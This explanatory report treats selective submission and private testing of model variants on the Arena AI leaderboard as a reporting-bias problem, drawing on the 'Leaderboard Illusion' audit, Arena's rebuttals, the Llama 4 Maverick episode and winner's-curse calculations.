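# Selective submission and private testing on AI leaderboards as a reporting bias problem

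## How a public record becomes biased when results can be withheld

Selective submission means testing several unreleased versions of an AI model on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best score. A leaderboard ranks models by their results on a shared test, and readers use it as a record of how good the models are. If developers see a score before they decide whether to publish it, the published scores will tend to be high partly because of luck.

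Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. Drug companies ran many trials and published the ones that came out well, so doctors overestimated some drugs. Much of the vocabulary for the problem and several of the remedies come from medicine.

The main AI example is Arena, which ranks models by the votes of ordinary visitors. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), visitors have submitted more than 10 million comparisons, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model.

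### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena has no answer key. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor writes their own prompt and two models chosen by the platform reply side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The platform shows the models' names only after the vote.

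According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the ranking only if the visitor cast them while the models' names were hidden. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, describes a keyword filter that removes conversations mentioning a model or company by name, which stops visitors from simply asking a model what it is. The paper also explains that Arena asks for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because thousands of strangers will not share a grading standard, but each can say which of two answers they prefer.

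A plain count of wins would be unfair, because some models face harder opponents than others. Arena therefore fits a score to each model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. If models A and B have scores a and b, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The 400 is a convention from chess ratings. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with e and no 400, which changes only the units. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, and equal scores give a probability of one half.

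In December 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had a score of 1217 and an older version of GPT-4 had 1153, a gap of 64 points. Dividing −64 by 400 gives −0.16, and 10 to the power −0.16 is about 0.69, so visitors would prefer the newer model in about 1/(1 + 0.69), or 59%, of battles. The same formula gives a win rate of 64% for a 100-point lead and 51.4% for a 10-point lead, which no single user would notice.

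The software estimates the models' scores from visitors' votes. It finds the set of scores that would make those votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The first ranking, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch post by the research organisation that ran the site, covered nine models and 4,700 votes. It used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts a rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. An update that December, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), announced the change to the current method, Bradley–Terry. The organisers reasoned that most models, unlike chess players, do not improve or decline, so the order of the battles should make no difference.

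Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that narrows as a model receives more votes. In the ranking rule that Chiang and colleagues set out, one model counts as ahead of another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. This makes a model unlikely to rank lower than it deserves. The rule doesn't similarly protect against a model ranking too high, although they note that reversing the comparison would.

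*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena, states the assumptions behind this procedure. Two models can be compared without battling each other, because if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, the formula predicts that A would beat C. But some chain of battles must connect every model to every other, and the battles behind each score must be an unbiased sample, meaning that nobody has picked among the results after seeing them.

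Withholding scores violates the sampling assumption. Suppose a developer enters the same model under two labels. Voters compare each copy with different opponents on different prompts, and the voters themselves differ, so the two scores will differ a little by chance. Sampling error is the chance difference between a measured score and the score that unlimited votes would give. If the developer publishes only the higher score, that score will be too high on average, even though every vote is genuine.

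Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, and its software reweights the battles to compensate. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's current rulebook, states that scores "remain unbiased" however the platform sets these frequencies. That may well be true, but reweighting doesn't correct for a developer's choice of which finished score to publish, because no one can tell from the votes for the published model that there were other candidates.

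### Why developers and Arena both want private tests

A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that a developer tests on a leaderboard under an anonymous label, and only the developer receives the score. Under Arena's rules of April 2026, the platform adds the variant, collects at least 1,000 votes, sends the developer the result and takes the variant down. The developer may withdraw the variant before the votes are collected. Any developer may test several variants, as the system's capacity allows.

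Once a test of an already public model has started, nobody can pause or end it, and Arena publishes the score when the test finishes. Developers can see a score before deciding whether to make it public only if the model is unreleased. If a developer later releases a variant that it tested privately, Arena lists the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

Developers have an ordinary reason to want private testing. Singh and colleagues write that near the end of a project, a company usually has several candidate models that differ in their final training or settings. Each is better at some tasks, but overall they are close. Blind votes from a large public help the company choose between them, because the votes are good evidence of what users will like. The developer also receives some of the conversations, which it can use to improve the model. Developers can test many variants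 this way, and the audit counted 27 from Meta alone before the release of its Llama 4 models. Even the auditors, who want strict limits, accept that there are valid reasons to offer private testing.

Pre-release testing also benefits the platform. LMSYS (2024) argued, in the policy that first set out rules for these tests, that previews of unreleased models attract users, whose votes the leaderboard needs for every model on it. By April 2025 LMArena had run more than 300 pre-release evaluations. In its reply to the audit, Arena's team defended the practice by arguing that a good benchmark should help people find the best model and that early feedback serves both developers and the public.

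Arena also has a financial interest in private testing. It sells detailed evaluations to AI companies, and when LMArena announced the service, it included models "awaiting release" among those covered. In June 2026, eight months after the launch, The Next Web put the income at an annual rate of $100 million. The company has promised to apply the same method to every model regardless of commercial interest, and selling evaluations is not evidence that it tilts the scores. But Arena would lose previews and visitors, and probably revenue, under a rule that made private tests less attractive to developers, so it has a stake in the matter when it argues that the tests do little harm.

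### Reporting bias, publication bias and outcome switching

Reporting bias is the distortion of the public record that arises when people decide whether to report a result based on what it shows.

A company runs ten trials of equal size on a new drug for depression. Each trial compares patients on the drug with patients on a placebo and records how many more points the drug group improved on a standard symptom scale. The ten differences are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their average is 1 point, which hardly any patient would notice. The company publishes only the trials that found 3 and 5. A doctor who reads every published trial sees two, with an average benefit of 4 points.

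Both papers may report their data accurately, and a referee who checked them line by line would find nothing wrong. The error comes from the eight results that the doctor cannot see. The distortion caused by missing studies is called publication bias. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called it the file drawer problem, after the place where disappointing studies end up. Journals reject some of these studies, but most are never submitted because the investigators do not write them up.

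A company can also bias the record with a trial that it does publish. In one of the trials that found a difference of 0, the plan named the symptom scale as the main measure of success, but the researchers also recorded sleep, appetite, anxiety and days off work. With that many measures, one may well favour the drug by chance. The company could see that sleep improved and write the paper as though sleep had always been the main measure. Reporting a different outcome from the one planned, after seeing the data, is called outcome switching.

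Selective submission most resembles publication bias, because the losing variants' results are never published. Developers can also switch outcomes. Arena keeps separate rankings for text, coding, vision and other uses, and a developer that waits for the results before choosing which ranking to advertise is doing what the drug company did with sleep.

### How far the comparison with medicine goes

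The main parts of the two systems match up as follows.

| Medicine | AI leaderboards | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Test run of one variant | Produces a result |
| Sponsor, often a drug company | Developer | Sees the result and decides what happens to it |
| Journal | Leaderboard | Puts results before the public |
| Register | Submission log | Lists every test, including those with no published result |

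A register is a public list on which a sponsor enters a trial before it begins, so that readers can later spot a trial that never led to a paper. A submission log would similarly let readers spot model variants whose results were never published. Arena's early policy provided part of such a log. LMSYS promised to occasionally release about a fifth of its voting data, including votes on models that had never appeared on the leaderboard, but it would label those models "anonymous", so readers could learn that unlisted models existed but not whose they were.

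A leaderboard is better placed than a journal to identify withheld results. A journal editor has no way of knowing about a trial that a sponsor never submits, but Arena runs every test itself and could compile a complete list of submissions from its own records.

The comparison is weakest in the first row of the table. The ten trials in the example all tested one fixed drug, so the eight unpublished results are evidence about the drug that the doctor prescribes. Ten private variants, however, are different models, so a low score for one that the developer abandoned is weak evidence about the one it released. Choosing the best of ten is also a normal part of making a product. A closer medical parallel would be a company that screens ten compounds and takes the most promising one forward. This is acceptable provided the chosen compound then goes through a fresh trial and the company does not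 present the screening result as proof of how well the compound works.

In their audit, Singh and colleagues show that the expected score of the best of several variants is higher than the expected score of any one of them, and they conclude that publishing only the best result inflates ratings. The inequality is correct, but it would hold even if Arena measured every variant perfectly, because some variants are better than others. Inflation in the strict sense is the gap between the winner's measured score and the score the same model would get from unlimited votes, and only sampling error produces that gap. Arena's team, by contrast, says that any sizeable gain must come from real improvements in the model. In most cases, a winning score reflects both real differences and sampling error, in proportions that depend on how much the variants truly differ and how many votes each one received.

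A finished trial's published result stays the same until someone runs another trial, whereas an Arena score keeps changing as visitors vote. Votes cast after release serve as a new trial because the developer did not use them to choose the variant. The effect of early luck should fade as these votes accumulate, if the score gives them enough weight.

The direction of the bias depends on which results the developer or sponsor prefers. High results are favourable on a leaderboard and in a trial of whether a drug works, so withholding makes the published numbers too high. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give serious help with harmful acts such as cyberattacks, the developer would usually prefer a low score, so withholding pushes the published numbers down. Similarly, a sponsor that publishes only the trials with few side effects makes its drug look safer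 than it is.

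## What is known about private testing on Arena

The voting data that Arena had released by early 2025 left out the battles of private variants, so outsiders could not use it to count those variants. The best evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit that Singh and colleagues posted in April 2025 and presented later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They identified the private variants by sending prompts that asked for the model's identity.

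### How the auditors found the variants

The audit draws on about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the battles come from files that Arena published, which name the two models and the winner but usually omit the conversation. The auditors also used old copies of the leaderboard. Several of them work at Cohere, a Canadian AI company with its own models on Arena, so they had data that most outsiders lack. Arena had given Cohere 43,729 battles involving Cohere's models, and Cohere had kept the prompts that Arena's visitors sent to those models.

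None of these records showed other companies' private variants, so the auditors wrote a script that took part in about 150 Arena battles a day between January and March 2025, 5,864 in all. The script first asked both models "Who are you?" and sometimes also asked who had trained them. It then asked a question easy enough that their answers would match, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

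After each vote, Arena showed which two models had competed. Released models appeared under their own names, and private variants appeared under codenames such as "goose" or "unicorn-engine-3". However, a private variant's first reply, given before the vote, often included its developer's name. When replies from the same codename included the same company's name across several battles, the auditors attributed the variant to that company. Arena's filter discards conversations that reveal a model's developer, so the auditors' scraping should not have changed any model's score.

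A scrape of this size would find most variants in regular use. If a variant took part in 1% of Arena's battles for one week, the script would have encountered it about ten times in its roughly 1,000 battles that week, and would almost never have missed it. If the variant took part in only 0.1% of battles, the script would have missed it about a third of the time.

### How many variants each company tested

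In March, the auditors also scraped about 500 battles from Arena's vision board, which ranks models on their answers about images. The table shows how many codenames they attributed to each company.

| Developer | Main board | Additional on vision board | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 | 43 |
| Google | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 3 |
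| Nvidia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each | 0 | 1 each |

The auditors found no private variants from academic labs. Cohere is in the table partly because they entered variants of its models to measure the benefit of private testing.

The auditors could not attribute 14 further codenames, among them "kiwi" and "pineapple". Even if all 14 belonged to Google, Meta would still have the most on the main board, with 27 to Google's 24. Self-identification is not fully reliable because a model can be wrong about who made it or decline to answer, as Amazon's "raspberry" did in most of its replies. The auditors published the codenames with sample replies and invited companies to correct them.

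The table counts codenames, and two codenames can belong to the same model, as when the auditors submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. Meta may therefore have had fewer than 27 distinct candidates on the main board.

Other errors probably make the counts too low. The auditors did not scrape Arena's coding boards. LMArena reported in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Cohere had tested nine pre-release models since January 2025, while the audit lists six. The scrape did not cover April, which may explain part of the difference. LMArena added that nine was two to three times as many as labs like xAI and OpenAI had tested, which implies three to five each. The audit found three for OpenAI and one for xAI.

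The table is also a poor guide to how the companies compare over a whole year, because Meta was about to launch Llama 4 and a company with no launch that spring would have had little reason to test anything. Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was already well established. They point to November 2024, when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th and another Google model regained the lead on the 21st. They consider it unlikely that one company would take first place twice within a week without testing several variants at once. Their guess is reasonable, but a company that released each new version as soon as it was ready could produce the same pattern.

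The auditors could see that private variants existed but not how they scored, so they could not check whether Meta published its highest scorer or how far that model led the others. The counts show that companies had the opportunity to submit selectively, on a large scale in Meta's case. Their incentives suggest that they used that opportunity, and this inference is fairly safe because Arena itself describes the tests as a way for developers to find their best model.

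### The auditors' own interest

In *Tech firms are gaming the most popular ranking of AI models*, Hemmadi (2025) reported that eight of the paper's 13 authors were affiliated with Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. Cohere's newest model at the time, Command A, ranked 19th on the board, so the company had something to gain if people trusted the ranking less.

The authors disclose the connection and explain that the study began with a complaint. After Cohere submitted its Aya Expanse model in October 2024, they thought it was appearing in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. They asked Arena about this in November, and during those discussions they learned that some developers were testing several variants privately.

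This history is a reason to be cautious about the paper's more accusatory language, such as its claim that a small group of "preferred" companies benefited. It matters less for the counts, which other people can check against the list of codenames. LMArena rebutted the paper claim by claim but did not dispute the figure of 27 for Meta. Hemmadi reports, however, that Cohere Labs corrected its figures for Google after publication.

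### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Three weeks before the audit appeared, Arena had a public dispute with Meta about a different problem. Meta had just released Llama 4, a family of downloadable models. In the launch announcement, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Meta credited one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Many people still call Arena scores Elo ratings.) According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this score put Maverick second on the board, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

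The experimental version differed from the one Meta released. Users who tried the official Maverick soon noticed it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the model on the leaderboard. Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of its battles. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, and took this as a sign that Meta had tuned it for the benchmark.

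In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena mainly blamed Meta. It said Meta had not interpreted Arena's policy as it expects developers to, and had not made clear enough that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to update its rules and test the downloadable version.

The released version of Meta's Maverick did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been available for some time. The site quotes a user's post from 11 April that put the released Maverick in 32nd place.

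In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes a January 2026 Financial Times interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, acknowledged that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

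Substituting one model for another is a different fault from selective submission. Arena's visitors may well have liked the experimental Maverick's answers as much as its score indicated. More votes would not have brought the score down to the released model's level, because the votes were for a different model. In the drug example, this would be like testing one compound and selling another under the same name.

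Selective submission and substitution can also occur together. In the conference version of the audit, Singh and colleagues describe a developer that tested 27 private variants before one of its models appeared in second place. If the experimental Maverick was one of those 27, its score may have included some luck from the selection, on top of the advantage from its style. The large drop to the released version can't be used to measure that luck, because the two models were different.

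### Unequal access to voters' prompts

Private testing also gives developers data, because a company can learn more about what Arena's visitors ask when its models appear in more battles. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often have someone else host them. Those who do must use public data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20% of the battles involving their models.

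Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from its share of battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google had 19.2%. Proprietary models together had 61.4%. Another 83 open-weight models, which have downloadable weights but are not fully open-source, had 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had the remaining 8.9%.

LMArena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models made the board look more closed than it was, because its own statistics put open models at 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different things. The audit's open-weight and open-source shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

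Several of Arena's practices contributed to the imbalance. Companies with more private variants collected more prompts. The auditors report that when Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. In the scrape, the highest share of battles that any one model took part in on a single day was about 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

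These daily maximums exaggerate the usual rates. The script entered only about 150 battles a day, so a model that took part in 25% of battles on average would have exceeded 30% on roughly one day in twelve by chance. Picking each company's highest day favours days when chance raised the rate, the same statistical mistake the auditors criticise in the leaderboard. Still, chance can't explain a tenfold gap between Google and Reka.

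Arena does not deny the gap. It shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way, and LMArena says its policy explained this. The auditors reply that a December 2024 policy post committed Arena to a consistent rate across models. They also note that Arena's founding paper proposed choosing pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking, but they found no evidence that the site did so.

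Arena also stopped showing many models without announcing it. The auditors found that 205 of the 243 models had a sampling rate near zero, while Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had stopped showing 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models, a modest difference. The lack of notice is the more serious finding, and Arena accepted it. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as revised in mid-2025, the site lists retired models publicly.

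Retiring a model can affect scores because the mix of prompts changes over time. The non-English share rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the score of a model that left early doesn't reflect that change. The auditors simulated four models on two kinds of task and withdrew one model halfway through, as the mix of tasks shifted. The final ranking differed from the ranking when all four stayed. Because the auditors chose the win rates, the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it distorted Arena's.

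### Does the extra data help?

Past prompts are useful to a developer only if future ones resemble them, and to some extent they do. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January 2025, or 9% if near-duplicates are included.

To test the effect of training on such data, the auditors fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, which means they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples for the three copies, and the amount of training was the same. The auditors then gave each copy the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's team had compiled from difficult user questions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

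The copy without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7% and the 70% copy won 49.9%. The paper's headline figure of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. So the Arena data made the model much better at Arena-like prompts and, if anything, slightly worse at the knowledge test.

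LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a static test judged by a language model, so the experiment is not reliable evidence about scores on Arena, where people vote. The auditors reply that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. That correlation comes from comparing many general-purpose models, and it need not hold for a model trained on Arena's own data. Such a model may learn to give answers that appeal more to GPT-4o, the judge, than to people.

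LMArena is right about the number. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raising a win rate against one opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% corresponds to a gain of about 200 points, and nobody has shown that training on Arena data would raise a model's Arena score by that much. But it is hard to doubt that the training helps, since Arena offers developers the data so that they can improve their models. How companies actually use the data is unknown. Singh and colleagues think some probably train on it, and add that a developer could benefit without doing so, for example by using the prompts to decide which other training data to emphasise.

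The more basic answer from Arena's team, according to The Decoder, is that it is a good thing if testing and data help developers satisfy millions of people's preferences. That is a fair point for Arena's visitors. It is less reassuring for someone who uses the ranking to choose a model for legal research or customer service, because a model can rise in the ranking by getting better at the questions Arena's visitors happen to ask.

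### Was the policy secret, and was access equal?

Arena first replied on X. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quotes the central reply: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison found this disappointing because a developer can see the scores before deciding which model to release. The rule prevents a company from advertising the score of a model it has abandoned, but it does not prevent selective submission. The Maverick episode had also just shown that Arena did not always manage to enforce the rule.

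The longer response left little disagreement about how private testing works. The two sides still disagree about whether Arena had disclosed that developers could test several variants and whether every developer had the same opportunity to do so. Their estimates of how many points private testing is worth also differ widely.

LMArena rejects the charge of an "unstated policy", pointing out that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. Those rules did describe private testing, but LMArena promised in the same response that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. The mid-2025 revision included that statement. Readers of the earlier rules could have learned that private tests existed, but not that one company might run 27 of them. The auditors' word "undisclosed" is therefore fair for the scale of private testing,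 but too strong for the practice itself.

LMArena says that any developer may submit as many variants as it likes, provided there is capacity, and that larger labs submit more because they build more. In a post reproduced in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, the company argued that if one developer chooses to run more tests than another, "this does not mean the second model provider is treated unfairly".

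Arena accepted nine pre-release models from Cohere while the company was criticising it, which is decent evidence that developers could test privately if they asked. It doesn't show that smaller developers knew they could ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Cohere had put models on the board since March 2024 but ran no private tests until after it heard about the practice from Arena that November. The paper infers from the absence of academic labs among the private testers that Arena had told only certain developers. Academic labs could also be absent because universities train fewer large models and have less reason to keep them secret before a launch.

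Arena's dated record of requests and refusals could settle the question of access. It would also show what "capacity" means in practice, including which requests go first when there are more than Arena can handle.

Equal access to private testing would solve only part of the problem. If every developer could test 27 variants and keep 26 scores private, no developer would have an unfair advantage, but readers would still see only the scores that developers chose to publish. Arena's defence is mostly about fairness between companies, as are many of the auditors' complaints, but reporting bias depends on how many results are missing and why.

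After Arena's response, Singh, Nan and colleagues changed how they presented their findings more than the findings themselves. They now report the confidence intervals that LMArena had criticised them for omitting from their own Arena experiment. The NeurIPS abstract no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI, but it still refers to "undisclosed private testing practices" that benefit "a handful of providers". Their conference slides repeat the findings on private testing, data access and retired models.

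### Private testing in 2026

Arena still allows private testing and now advertises it. On its help page, as of September 2026, Arena invites visitors to try codenamed models still in development and explains that the number of variants differs by company. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version of Arena's rules online in October 2026, still permits multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". Under the April rules, developers were "all" allowed to do this. Arena has since removed the word "all", which may be only an editorial change.

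Much less is known about how often companies use this permission. The rules do not require Arena or the developer to publish the number of variants behind a score. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, a profile for investors, mentions "300 plus" pre-release tests, but LMArena had already reported that figure in April 2025, so it is weak evidence about 2026. The most recent count by company appears to be Singh and colleagues' from the first three months of 2025.

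Someone could repeat their scrape, but the method works only if private variants correctly name their developer when asked. A developer that wanted to hide its tests could easily train or instruct its models not to.

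## Estimating how much selection raises a score

We can estimate how much luck raised a published best score from the number of variants, the number of votes each one received and how much the variants truly differ. Identical variants are the easiest case, because their scores differ only by luck.

### The sampling error of one score

A variant that is exactly as good as its opponents wins half of its battles in the long run. Over n battles, its win rate typically differs from 50% by about 0.5/√n, which is called the standard error. About two-thirds of results fall within one standard error of the true rate. With 3,000 battles, the standard error is 0.0091, or 0.9 percentage points.

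To express this error in Arena points, first turn the win rate p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, the log-odds change four times as fast as the win rate, so their standard error is 4 × 0.5/√n, or 2/√n. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Arena points. Multiplying the two gives

standard error ≈ (400/ln 10) × (2/√n) ≈ 347/√n points

This comes to 6.3 points with 3,000 votes and 11.0 points with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many votes.

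The formula gives only an approximate standard error. Uneven contests carry less information, so a variant that wins 75% of its battles has a standard error of 7.3 points at 3,000 votes. Uncertainty in its opponents' scores adds some error. Ties reduce the error, because Arena counts a tie as half a win, which is never far from the average result.

### The best of several identical variants

The winner's curse is the tendency for the highest-scoring option to be overestimated. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, note that researchers have long known about it in auctions, genetics and clinical trials but have rarely examined it in tests of language models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call the advantage of entering copies of a model the "lottery ticket" effect, because each copy receives its own random draw of votes.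 They prove that entering copies can be advantageous even when all the entries are public.

Suppose a developer enters ten copies of one model. Each copy has a 6.7% chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard errors too high, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − 0.067)¹⁰, or 50%. The highest-scoring copy therefore has a 50% chance of being overestimated by at least 1.5 standard errors. Its average overestimate is 1.54 standard errors.

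The same reasoning gives a constant for each number of copies. Multiplying it by the standard error gives the expected gain from luck, in points.

| Copies tested | Constant | Gain at 3,000 votes each | Gain at 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 11.8 | 20.5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 24.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 15.9 | 27.6 |

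The gain grows slowly with the number of copies and shrinks faster as each copy receives more votes. Ten copies with 1,000 votes each give a larger expected gain than 100 copies with 3,000 votes each. Under rules updated in April, Arena (2026) guarantees only 1,000 votes per private test, although it says most tests receive more.

These figures assume that the developer always publishes the top scorer and that the copies' sampling errors are independent. Luck will raise the published score less if the developer also weighs cost or results on other tests, or if the variants' errors are positively correlated.

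A model with a 14-point lead wins only 52% of battles, but the leading models are so close that 14 points can change their order. Hays and colleagues report that in March 2026 the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, they were 56 points apart, or about three points per place, so 14 points would move a model roughly five places. Arena's 2026 list of the top performers for their cost includes four models within 13 points of each other, at 1506, 1505, 1500 and 1493.

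### When the variants differ in quality

Real candidates differ in quality. Let σt be the spread of their true Arena scores, meaning the standard deviation of the scores that unlimited votes would give, and let σe be the standard error of each measured score. When two sources of variation are independent, their squares add, so the measured scores have a spread of √(σe² + σt²). The best of N variants will on average score this far above the developer's average variant:

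expected lead = constant for N × √(σe² + σt²)

With 20 variants, a true spread of 25 points and 3,000 votes each, the measured spread is √(40 + 625), or 25.8 points. Multiplying by 1.87 gives an expected lead of 48 points.

To find out how much of this lead is luck, imagine that each variant's score is the sum of many small, independent contributions of the same typical size. Because squares add, 625 of these contributions would come from quality for every 40 from sampling error. The developer sees only the total, so its choice cannot favour one kind of contribution over the other, and on average each contributes equally to the winner's lead. The share that is luck is therefore

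σe² / (σe² + σt²) = 40/665 ≈ 6%

About 3 of the 48 points, or 6 per cent, come from sampling error. The other 45 reflect real differences in quality and would remain with unlimited votes. This split is exact if quality and sampling error are independent and both follow a bell curve.

The next table keeps the number of variants at 20 and changes the true spread.

| True spread | Expected lead, 3,000 votes | Of which luck | Expected lead, 1,000 votes | Of which luck |
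|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 22.5 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 22.1 | 6.3 | 27.7 | 15.2 |
| 25 | 48.2 | 2.9 | 51.0 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 94.1 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 4.4 |

As the true spread between variants grows, the winner's lead grows but the part due to luck shrinks, because a variant that is much better than the others doesn't need luck to win. A very large gain from private testing is therefore mostly real. This supports LMArena's statement that "any non-trivial boost" must come from substantial improvements in the model, but only when the variants differ a lot. If 20 near-identical variants with a true spread of 5 points receive 1,000 votes each, the winner leads the average by 23 points, 19 of which are due to luck.

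### Why the auditors and Arena disagreed

The auditors' most disputed evidence was a simulation. They drew the true scores of a family of variants from a bell curve centred on 1200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times for each family size from 1 to 50. The main text of their paper gives the increase in the best score as about 100 points for ten variants, but an appendix gives it as 50 points for 20 variants in the same simulation.

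Gains of 100 points from ten variants and 50 points from 20 can't both be right, since the gain should rise with the number of variants. Dividing each gain by the constant for its number of variants gives a true spread of 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal from Arena's side, attributes a third result to the simulation, a gain of 100 points from 20 variants, which implies a spread of 54. The NeurIPS abstract by Singh and colleagues gives no figure for the gain.

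A spread of 65 points is implausible for one company's final candidates. It is larger than the 56 points that separated the first and 20th models on the leaderboard in early 2026. It is also hard to reconcile with the auditors' view that a company's final candidates are close overall.

*Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the choice of spread entirely determines the result, and that the simulation mixes real differences between models with chance differences between scores. Both objections are correct. As the main text describes it, the simulation uses only true scores and no votes, so none of its 100 points come from chance.

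LMArena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real Arena data, and reported a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The auditors made the same calculation for identical variants in their appendix, and their result is much closer to LMArena's than the two sides' public argument suggests.

| Calculation | Variants | Votes each | Gain in points | What the gain consists of |
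|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors, main text | 10 | None | About 100 | Real differences |
| Auditors, appendix | 20 | Not stated | 50 | Mostly real differences |
| Auditors, appendix | 50 identical | 3,000 | 17.7 | Luck |
| LMArena | 50 identical | 3,000 | About 11 | Luck |
| Formula above | 50 identical | 3,000 | 14.3 | Luck |

The auditors' figure of 17.7 points is too high because they used the approximation √(2 ln N) instead of the exact constant. The approximation is accurate only for extremely large N, and for 50 variants it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25. LMArena's figure of 11 may be lower than 14.3 because real Arena data contain ties. If 40% of battles were ties, the formula would also give 11.

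The current rules guarantee each model only 1,000 votes, but LMArena, in its rebuttal, calls the effect of selection tiny on the grounds that each model receives at least 3,000 and nobody tests more than 50 variants. Because the error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, LMArena's estimate of 11 points would become 19 at the guaranteed minimum.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about what "bias" means. The auditors count the winner's whole lead over the developer's average variant, so they conclude that selection bias "does not vanish" however many votes Arena collects. Arena's team counts only the sampling error, which falls to zero as votes accumulate. Arena's definition is the right one for judging whether a published score is accurate, and by that definition the auditors' figure of 100 points greatly overstates the problem.

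If the finalists' true scores are close, with a spread of perhaps 10 points, the best of 27 variants would score about 24 points above the average variant at 3,000 votes, with 7 of those points due to luck. At 1,000 votes, the lead would be 30 points, with 16 due to luck. Arena has the private scores needed to measure the spread instead of guessing it.

### Two tests with Cohere's models

The auditors also ran two small experiments on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling Arena that they were the same model. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

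LMArena replied that the scores, with confidence intervals, were 1069 (±27) and 1054 (+18/−22). It argued that the difference was within the expected noise because these intervals overlap.

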